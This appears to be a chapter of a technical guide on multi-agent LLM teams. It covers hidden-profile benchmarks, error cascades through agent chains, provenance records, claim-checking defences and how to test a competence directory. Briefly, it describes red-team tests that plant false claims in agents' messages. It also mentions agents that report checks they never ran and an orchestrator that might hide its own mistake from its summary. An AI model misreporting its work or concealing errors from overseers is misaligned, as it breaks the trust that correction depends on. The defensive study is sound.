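Human groups may fail even when their members have shared every fact. People tend to judge new facts by whether they fit an initial preference, and Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of groups would fail for this reason alone. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid groups for choosing the best candidate, but the groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

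### How agent teams do

HiddenBench, the benchmark in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026), contains 65 hidden profiles. The researchers wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and kept 57 of another 200 that GPT-4.1 generated. They kept a task only if single GPT-4.1 agents solved it at least 80 per cent of the time when given all the facts and at most 20 per cent of the time when given only one agent's share.

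In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire has blocked the truck. The right choice is North Hill, which people can still reach by road. The task is hard because the private facts matter in pairs. A high river doesn't look like an emergency to an agent that doesn't know about the dam, so an agent can't always tell that its own fact is decisive.

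Li and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. Anthropic ran a similar test on its own models in August 2026. Groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring or buying property. Each model had 400 attempts, and a group succeeded if most of its members voted for the right option.

| Test | Group after discussion | One agent with all the facts |
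|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench, average of 15 models | 30.1% | 80.7% |
| HiddenBench, best model in groups (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | About 85% | Nearly 100% |
| Anthropic, other Claude models | 17–36% | Nearly 100% |

After discussion, groups of most of the Claude models were right less often than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. A strong model can largely overcome the problem without special help, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic found that results improved with model intelligence, but Li and colleagues found no reliable link with either model size or individual accuracy. For example, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower in groups than it did alone with all the facts. So an operator can't assume that a model that reasons well alone will also share facts well.

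Both tests consist entirely of hidden profiles, so they don't show how often these arise in ordinary work. But splitting information among agents hurts performance even when no shared facts are misleading. For *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built decision tasks from real contracts, company filings, medical papers and software, and identified the facts each decision required. Across eight models, success was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were split among several agents than when one agent had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in the source documents.

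### Recording who holds which kind of fact

Telling agents only that their information differs doesn't help much. Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on three tasks, and accuracy rose from 23 to 37 per cent, still far below the 73 per cent that single agents reached when given all the facts. A directory can give agents more specific information, and this helped Pappu and colleagues' teams in the student-president exercise but not in the moon-survival one.

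The orchestrator also has to ask the right questions. On 59 finance problems, Park and colleagues compared teams in which the agents spoke in turn with teams in which an orchestrator chose each speaker and asked it a question. Taking turns worked better, by 17.8 points when each agent held one necessary fact and by 31.4 points when one agent held all but one of the necessary facts. The orchestrator nearly always called on the agents it needed, but its questions were too narrow, so an agent with several important facts might report only one.

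The researchers then replayed the coordinated discussions with the same speakers in the same order. They added labels for the kinds of fact each chosen agent held, without revealing the facts, and told the agent to report on every kind. This cut the extra disadvantage of having one agent hold most of the facts from 15.5 points to 5.9. Replacing the coordinator's question with "It is your turn to contribute" removed the disadvantage. The retrieval agent's entry could therefore list "tariffs, removal costs, contract dates", and the orchestrator should ask about all three, not just A's price.

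Labels that show how many agents know a fact may do harm. The deciding model in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) gave more weight to facts marked as known to more agents, as human groups do. The orchestrator can log which agents know each fact but leave their names out of the list of facts it gives the deciding agent.

### Asking for facts before any vote

The most direct remedy is to have every agent state what it knows before anyone votes. Li and colleagues compared three versions of this on 18 HiddenBench tasks. In the first, a "secretary" agent summarized after each round what the others had chosen to disclose. In the second, each agent spent two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarized the best evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. In the third, each agent's first message had to include all its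 information.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Secretary's summaries | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Facts and objections, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Full disclosure in the first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once the facts were shared, the agents nearly always used them correctly, so they failed mainly by not sharing them. Human groups are thought to be worse at using facts once they are shared. The gains may look larger here than they would elsewhere, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0 per cent with ordinary discussion across the whole benchmark.

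Full disclosure works only if each agent has a short list of facts. A HiddenBench agent has about a dozen sentences, while the retrieval agent may have read 50,000 tokens of documents and must decide what is relevant. The agent also needs enough room to answer. On legal problems, Park and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 teams succeeded 55.3 per cent of the time when messages were limited to 32 tokens and 78.6 per cent with a limit of 128, but did no better with 256. A second round also lets an agent recognize, after hearing about the dam, that the height of the river matters.

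Telling agents to share is less reliable than using a procedure that makes them disclose what they know. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information, accuracy on the three tasks reached only 47 per cent. The street-lamp team could do better by having a program list, from its logs, the documents that only one agent has opened. The orchestrator can then ask that agent what each document adds to the decision.

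Asking every agent for information can hurt a team's results if some agents have nothing useful to add. Park and colleagues tested this on 44 tax problems in which some agents held none of the necessary facts. When those agents had source documents to comment on, teams succeeded only 21.2 per cent of the time. Deleting their messages and leaving everything else unchanged raised the rate to 68.9 per cent. The orchestrator should accept "nothing to add" as an answer and ask agents for the source line behind each fact they report.

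Telling one agent to disagree is a riskier remedy. In groups of four on the same three tasks, doing so raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23 to 49 per cent but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 per cent.

### Steering the discussion

A program can decide after each message what the group needs next, rather than follow a fixed procedure. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. After each message, every agent reports a probability for each option. The system then calculates how uncertain the group is, how much the agents disagree, whether the last message repeated old information or added new evidence, and how long the discussion has become.

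It also looks for premature consensus. In the first few rounds, if the group's average probability for the leading option is above 70 per cent and the last message scored below 0.3 for new evidence, the system calculates:

premature consensus = average probability × (1 − new evidence)

If the street-lamp agents put an average of 80 per cent on supplier A after a message that scored 0.1, the result is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

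The simplest version of Consilience uses fixed rules to choose the next step. If the group is confident but has heard little new evidence, Consilience asks an agent to challenge the leading option. If the agents disagree, it asks one of them for an explanation. In both cases it picks the agent whose view differs most from the average. If the discussion is repetitive, it asks for a new fact, and otherwise it asks for a brief contribution. It sends these last two requests to the agent that has spoken least, since that agent is the most likely to have unshared facts.

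Across 12 models on HiddenBench, this version of Consilience was right 83 per cent of the time on average, compared with 26 per cent when agents spoke in a fixed order. A more elaborate version, in which a language model chose each step, scored 80 per cent. Babu and colleagues also tested removing one kind of step at a time, and accuracy fell most without the requests to agents that had spoken least. Much of the benefit may come from asking quiet agents for facts. The comparison with a fixed order is approximate because the scores seem to cover different sets of tasks. The Consilience scores are all multiples of 1/45, and the others are not.

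Consilience adds a statistical guarantee. In practice discussions, the researchers measure how far each proposed step falls short of the best available one, and use the results to set a limit on the shortfall that new proposals should stay within with a chosen probability. The guarantee covers only the system's own score for the state of the discussion, so it doesn't mean that the group will choose correctly. To check a proposal in use, the system must also try every possible step. With four kinds of step, it generates four messages and keeps one, so it could simply choose the best instead of checking the proposal against the limit.

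Training can teach agents to ask for facts. Park and colleagues trained small models on contract problems, rewarding them only for good final decisions. After training, the coordinator questioned every agent on all of the problems, up from 81 per cent, and the average score rose from 12 to 22 per cent. On merger agreements, which were not in the training data, the coordinator still questioned every agent, but the score barely changed (5.1 to 5.6 per cent).

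### Giving one agent everything

If the material is short and one agent is allowed to read all of it, giving everything to that agent is usually the best choice, and the team doesn't need a discussion. But a model can overlook facts in a long text, and weaker models often do. With all the facts in one prompt, the 12 models in the Consilience study averaged about 70 per cent on HiddenBench, 13 points below the steered groups. Most of that difference came from the smaller models. The five models that scored above 87 per cent with all the facts gained at most six points from steering.

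Collecting the facts each agent holds, without the documents, often gives most of the benefit. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) divided 16 clue cards among several agents, which had to pick the right answer from 12 options. The agents copied their clues into a standard form, a program checked each copy against its card, and one agent answered from the combined table. As the table's coverage of the decisive clues rose from 36 to 76 to 100 per cent, accuracy rose from 26 to 96 to 100 per cent. With the same number of model calls, a small Llama model that had the complete table scored 58 points higher than one almost nine times its size that reasoned from partial views.

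The documents may also be too long for one agent. If four agents have each read 300,000 tokens, a model that can take in a million can't read all of that text, but it can easily read 20 facts from each agent. This works only if the agents pick the right facts, and the teams in the *TeamGym* experiments lost the further 19.9 points because they failed to do so.

Privacy and access rules are stricter limits on what agents can share. If only the retrieval agent may open the council's contracts, the orchestrator can send that agent the other agents' facts and let it choose the supplier. The operator must still decide whether the choice itself would reveal something confidential.

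If two agents hold facts that neither may show the other, each could instead report how far its facts shift the odds. In the supplier example, the orchestrator would start with the shared odds of 4 to 1 for A and halve them for each of the four private facts, which gives 4 to 1 for B without disclosing any of them. The method needs well-calibrated agents, and it fails when facts matter only in combination, as with the river and the dam. In that case, someone allowed to see both sets of facts has to make the decision.

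## How misplaced trust spreads errors, and how to contain it

When only one agent holds a fact, the others may not notice if it is wrong. Suppose the July tariff notice gives two electricity prices, 28 pence a unit by day and 21 pence by night. Street lamps run at night, but the retrieval agent copies the day price into its summary. The coding agent works out from the council's inventory that the new lamps would use a million fewer units a year. The mathematics agent multiplies the two figures and reports a saving of £280,000 instead of £210,000.

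The orchestrator now finds the price of 28 pence in the retrieval agent's summary, the mathematics agent's calculation and the coding agent's program. If it treats these as three independent reports, each 90 per cent likely to be right, the log-odds rule gives a 99.9 per cent chance that the price is right. The real chance is still 90 per cent, because only one agent read the notice. The mathematics agent's good record makes the price seem even more credible, although that agent never checked it. This is an error cascade, in which one agent's mistake spreads through others that build on it.

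### How errors build up along a chain

Suppose a job passes through ten agents in turn, and each has a 5 per cent chance of making a mistake that spoils the result. If nobody checks the work, the result is right only when all ten agents avoid such a mistake, so it is wrong about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Now suppose each agent examines the work it receives and corrects half of the errors in it. If e is the chance that the incoming work is wrong, the chance that the outgoing work is wrong is:

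new error rate = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × e

The first term covers the agent's own mistakes, and the second covers inherited errors that it misses. The error rate is 5 per cent after one agent, 7.4 after two and 8.5 after three. As the chain grows, the rate levels off at 0.05/(1 − 0.475) = 9.5 per cent, the point at which another agent leaves it unchanged. Even if agents caught every inherited error, the rate would not fall below 5 per cent, because nobody checks the last agent's work.

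In the model, agents make mistakes independently, any uncorrected mistake makes the final answer wrong, and checking never spoils correct work. If each agent also spoiled 5 per cent of the correct work it received, the error rate would level off at 17 per cent instead.

The least realistic assumption is that every agent has a 50 per cent chance of catching an error, however many agents have already missed it. Agents on the same model may miss the same errors. Suppose half of errors are obvious to every agent and the other half to none. Each agent still catches half of the new errors it receives, so testing a single check would give the same result as before, but the errors that no agent can see accumulate.

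| Agents in the chain | Wrong without checks | Wrong with independent checks | Wrong with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.6% | 9.3% | 14.1% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.5% | 24.4% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 9.5% | 41.3% |

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that work in parallel. If three agents each write part of a program and each has a 10 per cent chance of making a mistake, the combined program is wrong 27.1 per cent of the time. A reviewer who catches half the mistakes reduces this to 14.3 per cent. This calculation also assumes that errors are independent.

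### How readily agents adopt an error

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a false claim as an infection. Each agent that has adopted the claim has a chance β of passing it to each agent that reads its messages in a given round. If an agent reads k others that have all adopted the claim, its chance of adopting it in that round is:

chance of adoption = 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

In a team of five agents that all read each other's messages, the best-fitting β was 0.37, which means an agent would adopt a claim 37 per cent of the time after reading it from one other agent and 75 per cent after reading it from three, even if all three were repeating the same source. In all four network structures tested, agents seldom dropped the claim afterwards. The researchers used a meaningless random code word as the claim, so the figures measure how easily agents copy text, not how well they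 judge a claim.

The model also gives a rule for predicting whether a claim will spread from a small start. The rule predicts growth if β times the spectral radius, a number calculated from the network of who reads whom, exceeds the rate at which agents drop the claim. The spectral radius is 4 for five agents that all read each other, 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four workers, and zero for a one-way chain. The rule therefore predicts no growth in the chain, yet the code word reached 92 per cent of agents there. Because the rule detects only growth through loops, which a one-way chain lacks, it cannot show whether a simple pipeline is safe.

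The researchers next tried a meaningful error, a plausible but outdated notice about where to find some data. They tested teams of three or four agents, built with six popular software frameworks, and put the notice in one agent's instructions. By the end, every agent had adopted the error in five of the frameworks, and 89 per cent of agents had in the sixth. Some teams had a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

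Models are trained to follow their instructions, so this test probably overstates how readily an agent would accept another agent's misreading. When the researchers put a plain false claim in an ordinary message, it seldom affected the final result, although in one combination of framework and task it did in 47 per cent of runs. In five of the six frameworks, false claims worded to sound authoritative affected the final result in at least 77 per cent of runs. An accidental error can sound authoritative too. The retrieval agent, for example, would attribute its wrong price to an official notice.

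An error does more damage if it starts with an agent that many others read. In two frameworks where a central agent directs the workers, an error planted in the central agent reached the whole team every time. When the error was planted in a worker, the infection rate was 9.7 per cent in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other. A mistake by the orchestrator is therefore likely to spread much further than the same mistake by the coding agent.

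Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time because later work builds on them. They counted the rounds of contaminated work that had accumulated by the time they intervened, which rose from 1.0 at the second step to 2.9 at the fourth and 3.9 at the sixth. This count would rise with delay even if late corrections worked perfectly, so it measures how much work the team may have to redo, not how strongly the agents resist correction.

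### When errors fade

Passing work along a chain can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten general subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split every answer into single claims and used reference facts and a language model judge to score how poorly the claims were supported, with zero meaning that every claim had full support. In the three-agent chains, this score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

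Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The researchers followed individual claims from one agent to the next to find out why.

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Made less wrong | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Kept as an error | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Made worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Correct, but spoiled or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
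| Changed in some other way | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Later agents corrected many of the errors, but they removed others by leaving out the claim. A shorter, vaguer answer can score well on a measure of unsupported claims while telling the reader less. In the street-lamp job, an agent that deletes a doubtful tariff avoids an error, but the council still needs the tariff.

The published averages match a fixed order of models, with GPT-5.3 always first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third, so part of the improvement may have come from ending with a model that makes fewer unsupported claims. But when Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order, GPT-5.3 scored better in last place (0.326 and 0.338) than in first (0.418 on average), so seeing earlier answers probably helped as well.

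The main difference between these chains and the teams that adopted the outdated notice is probably what the agents could check. Later agents know about photosynthesis from their training, so they can recognize a mistake in an earlier answer, but they can't know from training where a particular project keeps its data or what a council pays for electricity in July. In the chain model, the share of errors an agent catches would be fairly high for general knowledge and close to zero for private facts, unless the agent can open the source.

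### What the 17-fold figure measures

A widely quoted figure makes error cascades look far worse than the task results do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. The benchmarks covered web research, finance, planning in a game, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. The paper reports two quantities as "error amplification".

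One measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The paper reports a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3, although its overall success rates imply slightly lower values. The other measure is an estimate, based on the text in the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, and it ranges from 4.4 to 17.2.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to single agent | Factor estimated from logs | Average turns |
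|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Separate agents, answers joined without checking | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Agents debate with each other | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Orchestrator checks the agents' work | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Orchestrator, and agents also talk to each other | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

The 17.2 can't mean that teams failed 17 times as often, because the single agent already failed 53 per cent of the time and no team could fail even twice as often. Banu, citing an earlier version of the study, describes 17.2 and 4.4 as ratios of error rates. Kim and colleagues found that the log-based factor had no significant effect on task success once they accounted for other features of the teams. Each type of team had the same value for the factor on every benchmark, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the team's other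 features.

The study offers some evidence that checking helps contain errors. When an orchestrator or other agents checked a team's work, the rate of factual errors was on average 22.7 per cent lower than for a single agent. In teams without checks, it was 4.6 per cent higher. But the checked teams completed about the same share of tasks as a single agent and took 3.6 to 6.2 times as many turns. Success depended far more on the kind of task. With a checking orchestrator, it rose from 35 to 63 per cent on the finance tasks and fell from 57 to 28 per cent on the planning game, where each step depended on the one before.

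### Why general suspicion doesn't solve the problem

If agents accept errors too readily, an operator might tell them all to be more sceptical, and some models do need to be. Anthropic tested whether a "listener" agent could discover that one of its sources was lying. The listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts sent it partly overlapping reports, and one lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find out by noticing that one scout's reports contradicted the others'.

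Newer models generally did better. In the route task, Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time even as lies became more frequent, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. The researchers also scored two simple rules for comparison. One averaged all the reports, and the other ignored a scout once its contradictions with two others had identified it as the liar.

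The second rule works for the scouts because their reports cover some of the same facts. In the street-lamp team, if two agents remembered an old tariff from their training, the rule would override the retrieval agent, the only one that has read the notice. Hidden profiles create the same difficulty, and groups of most Claude models did badly on them. Anthropic argues that adjusting agents' general level of trust can't stop them both from trusting liars and from ignoring a correct lone dissenter, because making them more sceptical of one makes them more sceptical of the other. Pappu and colleagues' teams, for example, resisted a saboteur but also diluted their experts' advice.

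An invented case shows how much a general setting can lose. A lone agent contradicts its team 200 times. It is right in 90 of the 100 disputes where it has read a source that the others haven't, but in 20 of the 100 where everyone has the same evidence.

| Rule | Disputes settled correctly |
|---|---|
| Always believe the lone agent | 110 of 200 |
| Always believe the others | 90 of 200 |
| Believe the lone agent only if it has read a source the others haven't | 170 of 200 |

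Trust should therefore depend on which agent makes the claim, what the claim is about and what evidence the agent has seen. The directory already holds most of this information. It may show that the retrieval agent is good at finding documents but poor at reading tables, and the logs show which agent opened the notice. The orchestrator should trust that the retrieval agent found the right notice, but ask it for the line that contains the price.

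A program should apply this rule where possible. Anthropic found that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that consensus may not be evidence, but the models often failed to act on this unless prompted.

### Keeping track of where claims come from

To contain an error, the team first needs provenance, a record of which agent and source each claim came from. The record should also show which earlier claims each new one depends on. For the street-lamp job, the record might begin like this.

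| Claim | Made by | Depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lamps pay 28 pence a unit from July | Retrieval agent | Tariff notice, page 2 | Unchecked |
| 2. New lamps use a million fewer units a year | Coding agent | Lamp inventory | Checked |
| 3. The council saves £280,000 a year | Mathematics agent | Claims 1 and 2 | Unchecked |
| 4. The £1.4 million project pays for itself in five years | Orchestrator | Claim 3 and the supplier's quote | Unchecked |

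Xie and colleagues built a system that keeps a similar record and inspects every message before other agents receive it. A language model splits the message into single claims, and a smaller model compares each claim with those the system has already confirmed. The system passes claims that follow from confirmed ones, blocks claims that contradict them, and treats the rest as uncertain. In a test on claims labelled by people, the smaller model chose the right category only 71 per cent of the time, but it passed just 2.3 per cent of the claims it should have held back.

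### Counting sources instead of repetitions

With this record, a program can trace each claim back to its original sources before counting how many support it. Claim 1 has one source, however many agents repeat it. The council's latest electricity bill would be a second source if it also showed 28 pence for street lighting, but a council report that copied the price from the notice would not count as another source.

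A second agent can also read the notice, which can catch a misreading but not an error in the notice itself. As with voting, this helps only if the second agent answers independently and doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

Xie and colleagues' system prevents a claim from being accepted as fact just because it is repeated, although the system doesn't count sources. An uncertain claim stays uncertain until it follows from confirmed claims or passes a check against outside evidence. The experiments don't measure how much this rule contributes by itself.

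### Checking where a mistake would cost most

The provenance record also shows which claim is most useful to check. Claims 3 and 4 both depend on the price in claim 1, so checking claim 1 guards against a wrong price in all three. Redoing the mathematics agent's multiplication would take time without revealing the error, because the multiplication is correct.

A check is worth doing only if it takes less effort than the loss it is likely to prevent would justify. The team can skip checking the wattage of a single lamp, because a mistake there would barely change the total, but a wrong price distorts the savings for every lamp.

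Xie and colleagues planted false claims in messages in three frameworks, then tested three levels of checking. The lightest version passed uncertain claims on with a warning. The middle version checked uncertain claims only from influential agents, such as those that summarize or make the final decision. The strictest version checked all uncertain claims. The table also includes three other defences. The token and time figures cover only runs that ended with a usable result that didn't contain the planted error.

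| Defence | Results free of the planted error | Usable results free of the error | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Warn about uncertain claims | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Check influential agents' claims | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Check all uncertain claims | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Replace whole messages judged unsafe | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
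| Restrict which agent can act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

Checking only the influential agents gave almost as much protection as checking everyone, for about half the tokens. That fits the finding that errors spread furthest when they start at the centre of the network. Even the version that used the fewest tokens needed many more than runs with no defence, which averaged about 7,400.

Some results were weaker than the averages. In one framework, the cheapest version kept out only 58 per cent of one kind of planted claim. The system also checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A council may have no such reference for next July's tariff, and an extra check by a language model could then repeat the mistake. The tests used planted claims, so they don't show how well the system would catch an agent's own misreadings.

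### Withdrawing a claim and everything built on it

Suppose a check finds that the price should be 21 pence. Correcting claim 1 isn't enough, because the £280,000 saving and the five-year payback are still in the orchestrator's context. A program should follow the links in the record and mark both figures as unsupported. Claim 2 doesn't depend on the price, so it can stay. With the right price, the saving falls to £210,000 and the payback rises to six years and eight months.

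The team will often have reason to doubt a claim without knowing it is false. Suppose claim 1 has a 90 per cent chance of being right, claim 2 has a 98 per cent chance, and the mathematics agent combines them correctly 95 per cent of the time. If these chances are independent, the saving has a 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 84 per cent chance of being right. If a second reader disputes the price in claim 1 and that claim's chance falls to 50 per cent, the saving's chance falls to 47 per cent. The directory doesn't need to lower its estimate of the mathematics agent, because that agent did nothing wrong.

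The team should also look for other claims that may share the same fault. If the retrieval agent confused the columns of a table, every figure it took from that table is suspect, but the date it took from the first paragraph is probably fine. Any agent that has already used the wrong price needs a correction that names the old figure and the new one. If the price influenced many later decisions, restarting those agents from a point before they received it may be safer than adding a correction to a long context that repeats the old figure.

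Finding an error does little good unless the system also stops it from spreading. When Xie and colleagues' system finds a contradiction, it sends the message back to the agent that wrote it, with the rejected claim, the evidence against it and a request for a rewrite. After a limited number of attempts, it removes the rejected claim and lets the rest of the message through. The researchers tested what each part of the strictest version contributed by switching the parts off one at a time.

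| Version | Results free of the planted error | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't split messages into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |
| Doesn't screen or check claims | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| Doesn't block or return messages | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| No defence | 2.2% | 7,365 |

Without blocking, the system used almost five times as many tokens as an undefended team and gave almost no protection. An operator who only logs suspicious claims would use most of the tokens that containment requires but get little of the benefit. These tests mainly concern errors that the system can stop before delivery, and they don't separately measure how well a team recovers after several agents have built on a false claim.

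### Isolating a failing agent

If an agent keeps introducing errors, the orchestrator can stop sending it work and hold back its messages. Good reasons to do this include a run of failures that would be very unlikely given the agent's record, or evidence in the logs that it reported checks it never ran. One misread price is not a good reason, since even an agent with 95 per cent accuracy will make mistakes. The operator should keep the agent's logs, give its unfinished tasks to another agent, and review its recent claims, starting with those that the most other work depends on.

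Isolation can cover only some of the agent's tasks. The retrieval agent could continue to find documents while another agent reads the tables in them. Broad blocking can leave a team unable to finish its work. The last two defences in the comparison kept the planted error out of more than three-quarters of results, but fewer than one result in six was both usable and free of the error.

The replacement has to differ from the failing agent in whatever caused the failure. If the cause was a wrong claim in the agent's context, a fresh copy of the same model may work well, as long as it doesn't receive the old notes. If the model misreads two-column tables, a fresh copy will misread them too. The team may also lose access to information when an agent is isolated. If only the retrieval agent is allowed to open the council's contracts, the operator must authorize another agent or ask a council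 officer to read them. Before the isolated agent returns, it should pass a new qualification test on the kind of task it failed.

The orchestrator is the hardest agent to isolate, because it assigns the work and usually decides which messages to trust. If it is a language model, a separate program or a person should be able to suspend it. That program or person also needs to read the provenance record directly, because a failing orchestrator might omit evidence of its own mistake from its summary.

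## Testing whether the tracking works

The operator should first test the directory separately, because the team's success rate doesn't show whether the directory is correct. A team can finish most of its jobs with a wrong directory if the orchestrator ignores it or if every agent is good enough for the work, and a team with a correct directory can still fail.

Brandon and Hollingshead (2004), in *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations*, distinguish three qualities of a transactive memory system. Accuracy is how correct members' beliefs about each other's expertise are, sharedness is how far members have the same picture of the system, and validation is how far they take part in it. Validation doesn't mean that anyone has checked the beliefs, so it is high if every agent follows the directory, even a wrong one.

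Austin (2003), in *Transactive memory in organizational groups*, measured how much members of established work groups knew, how specialized they were, how much they agreed on who knew what, and how accurate those beliefs were. Groups with higher combined scores did better on their goals and were rated higher by insiders and outsiders. Peltokorpi (2021), in *The impact of external and internal group activities on transactive memory systems*, reports that the sample was 27 groups in clothing and sporting-goods firms and that accuracy was also related to performance. These are correlations in a small sample, and doing well may make it easier for groups to see who is good at what.

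### Accuracy on new results

To test accuracy, the operator freezes the directory and gives the agents new tasks with known answers, prepared in the same way as those for a qualification test. The tasks must be new because the directory's estimates came from the results already in it. Every agent should attempt every task, including agents that the orchestrator would rarely choose.

The Brier score measures how far the estimates are from what happened:

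Brier score = average of (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and lower scores are better. An estimate of 90 per cent adds 0.01 to the sum if the agent succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Suppose the mathematics agent gets 9 of 10 easy formulas and 6 of 10 hard ones right. The table compares three invented directories on these 20 tasks.

| Estimates for easy and hard formulas | Score on easy | Score on hard | Overall |
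|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.165 |
| 75% and 75% | 0.113 | 0.263 | 0.188 |
| 99% and 90% | 0.098 | 0.330 | 0.214 |

For each kind of task, the score has two parts:

(estimate − success rate)² + success rate × (1 − success rate)

The first part measures poor calibration, the gap between the estimate and the actual success rate. The second part remains even if the estimate is perfect, so a score of zero is rarely possible. For hard formulas, with an estimate of 90 per cent, the two parts are 0.09 and 0.24.

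An estimate of 75 per cent for everything is right on average, since the agent solved 15 of the 20. It still scores worse than separate estimates of 90 and 60 per cent because it doesn't distinguish easy formulas from hard ones. The operator should always calculate the score for a single overall rate. If the directory doesn't score better, its separate entries for each kind of task aren't helping. Twenty tasks are too few for this comparison, because detecting the gap of 0.0225 with 80 per cent probability would take about 230.

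Some errors in the estimates don't affect who gets the work. If every estimate is 10 points too high, the best agent still comes first, although the orchestrator may skip checks it should have run. The operator should also count how often the agent with the highest estimate did best on the new tasks, and how many successes the team would lose by choosing that agent when another did better.

A program can check entries about documents, tools and permissions against the logs and the access-control system, so these entries don't need probabilities. Any mismatch is an error to fix.

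### Agreement between separate directories

If agents keep their own directories, a program can compare which agent each directory lists as best for each kind of task. Disagreements can reveal errors even without an answer key. If the orchestrator's directory lists the retrieval agent as the best reader of tables and the coding agent's directory lists the mathematics agent, at least one directory is wrong, unless those two agents read tables equally well.

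Agreement among agents is much weaker evidence. Three agents that copied their entries from the same outdated agent cards would agree on all ten kinds of task even if the cards were right about only four. Wegner's couples could likewise have agreed on the wrong partner for some categories.

A wrong directory that everyone shares may do more harm than a disputed one, because no agent has a reason to question it. Peltokorpi warns that mistaken beliefs about expertise can direct information away from the real expert, and that a well-developed system can make a group overconfident in what it knows. The operator should test the directory's accuracy even when all the agents agree on it.

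### Whether the directory helps

An accurate directory may still go unused. Yan and colleagues found that human groups with developed transactive memory systems don't always share information well. To test whether the directory helps, the operator can run the same tasks under several conditions, including with and without the directory, and log which agents the orchestrator chooses. The operator can then check whether different choices lead to better results.

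| Compare the team and its directory with | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| The team's best single member | Whether dividing the work was worthwhile |
| The same team without competence estimates | Whether the estimates help, for whatever reason |
| The same team with estimates shuffled between agents | Whether it matters that each estimate describes the right agent |

The operator should choose the best single member using earlier results, not scores on this test, and give it a similar token budget and every document it is allowed to read.

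"Best member" can also mean either the best model on each question or the best single model across a benchmark. Pappu and colleagues report that teams on five benchmarks fell 6.3 to 41.1 per cent short of their best member in the first sense, measured as the share of questions that at least one model got right. The same teams fell 0.6 to 14.3 per cent short of the best single model on each benchmark. An operator deciding whether to replace a team with one agent needs the smaller figures.

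The shuffled directory has the same length and format as the correct one, so it controls for any effect of adding text about the agents. The following invented success rates show how to read the results.

| Correct estimates | No estimates | Shuffled estimates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 60% | The orchestrator follows the estimates, and they help |
| 80% | 70% | 80% | The added text helps for another reason, such as encouraging delegation |
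| 70% | 70% | 60% | The orchestrator follows the estimates but chose as well without them |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | The orchestrator ignores the estimates, or the agents are equally good |

If the best member scored 85 per cent alone, even the team in the top row would be a poor choice, unless access rules made it necessary.

Chu, Joseph and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (2026). Six agents on the same model answered questions, and each agent had a different passage to read. The same two agents always received the useful passages, and the other four received irrelevant ones. In each of three rounds, a program chose whose answer each agent would read before revising its own. After 40 questions, the program had a record of whose answers had helped. It began the next 40 questions with that record, an empty one, or a shuffled one, and continued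 to learn in each case.

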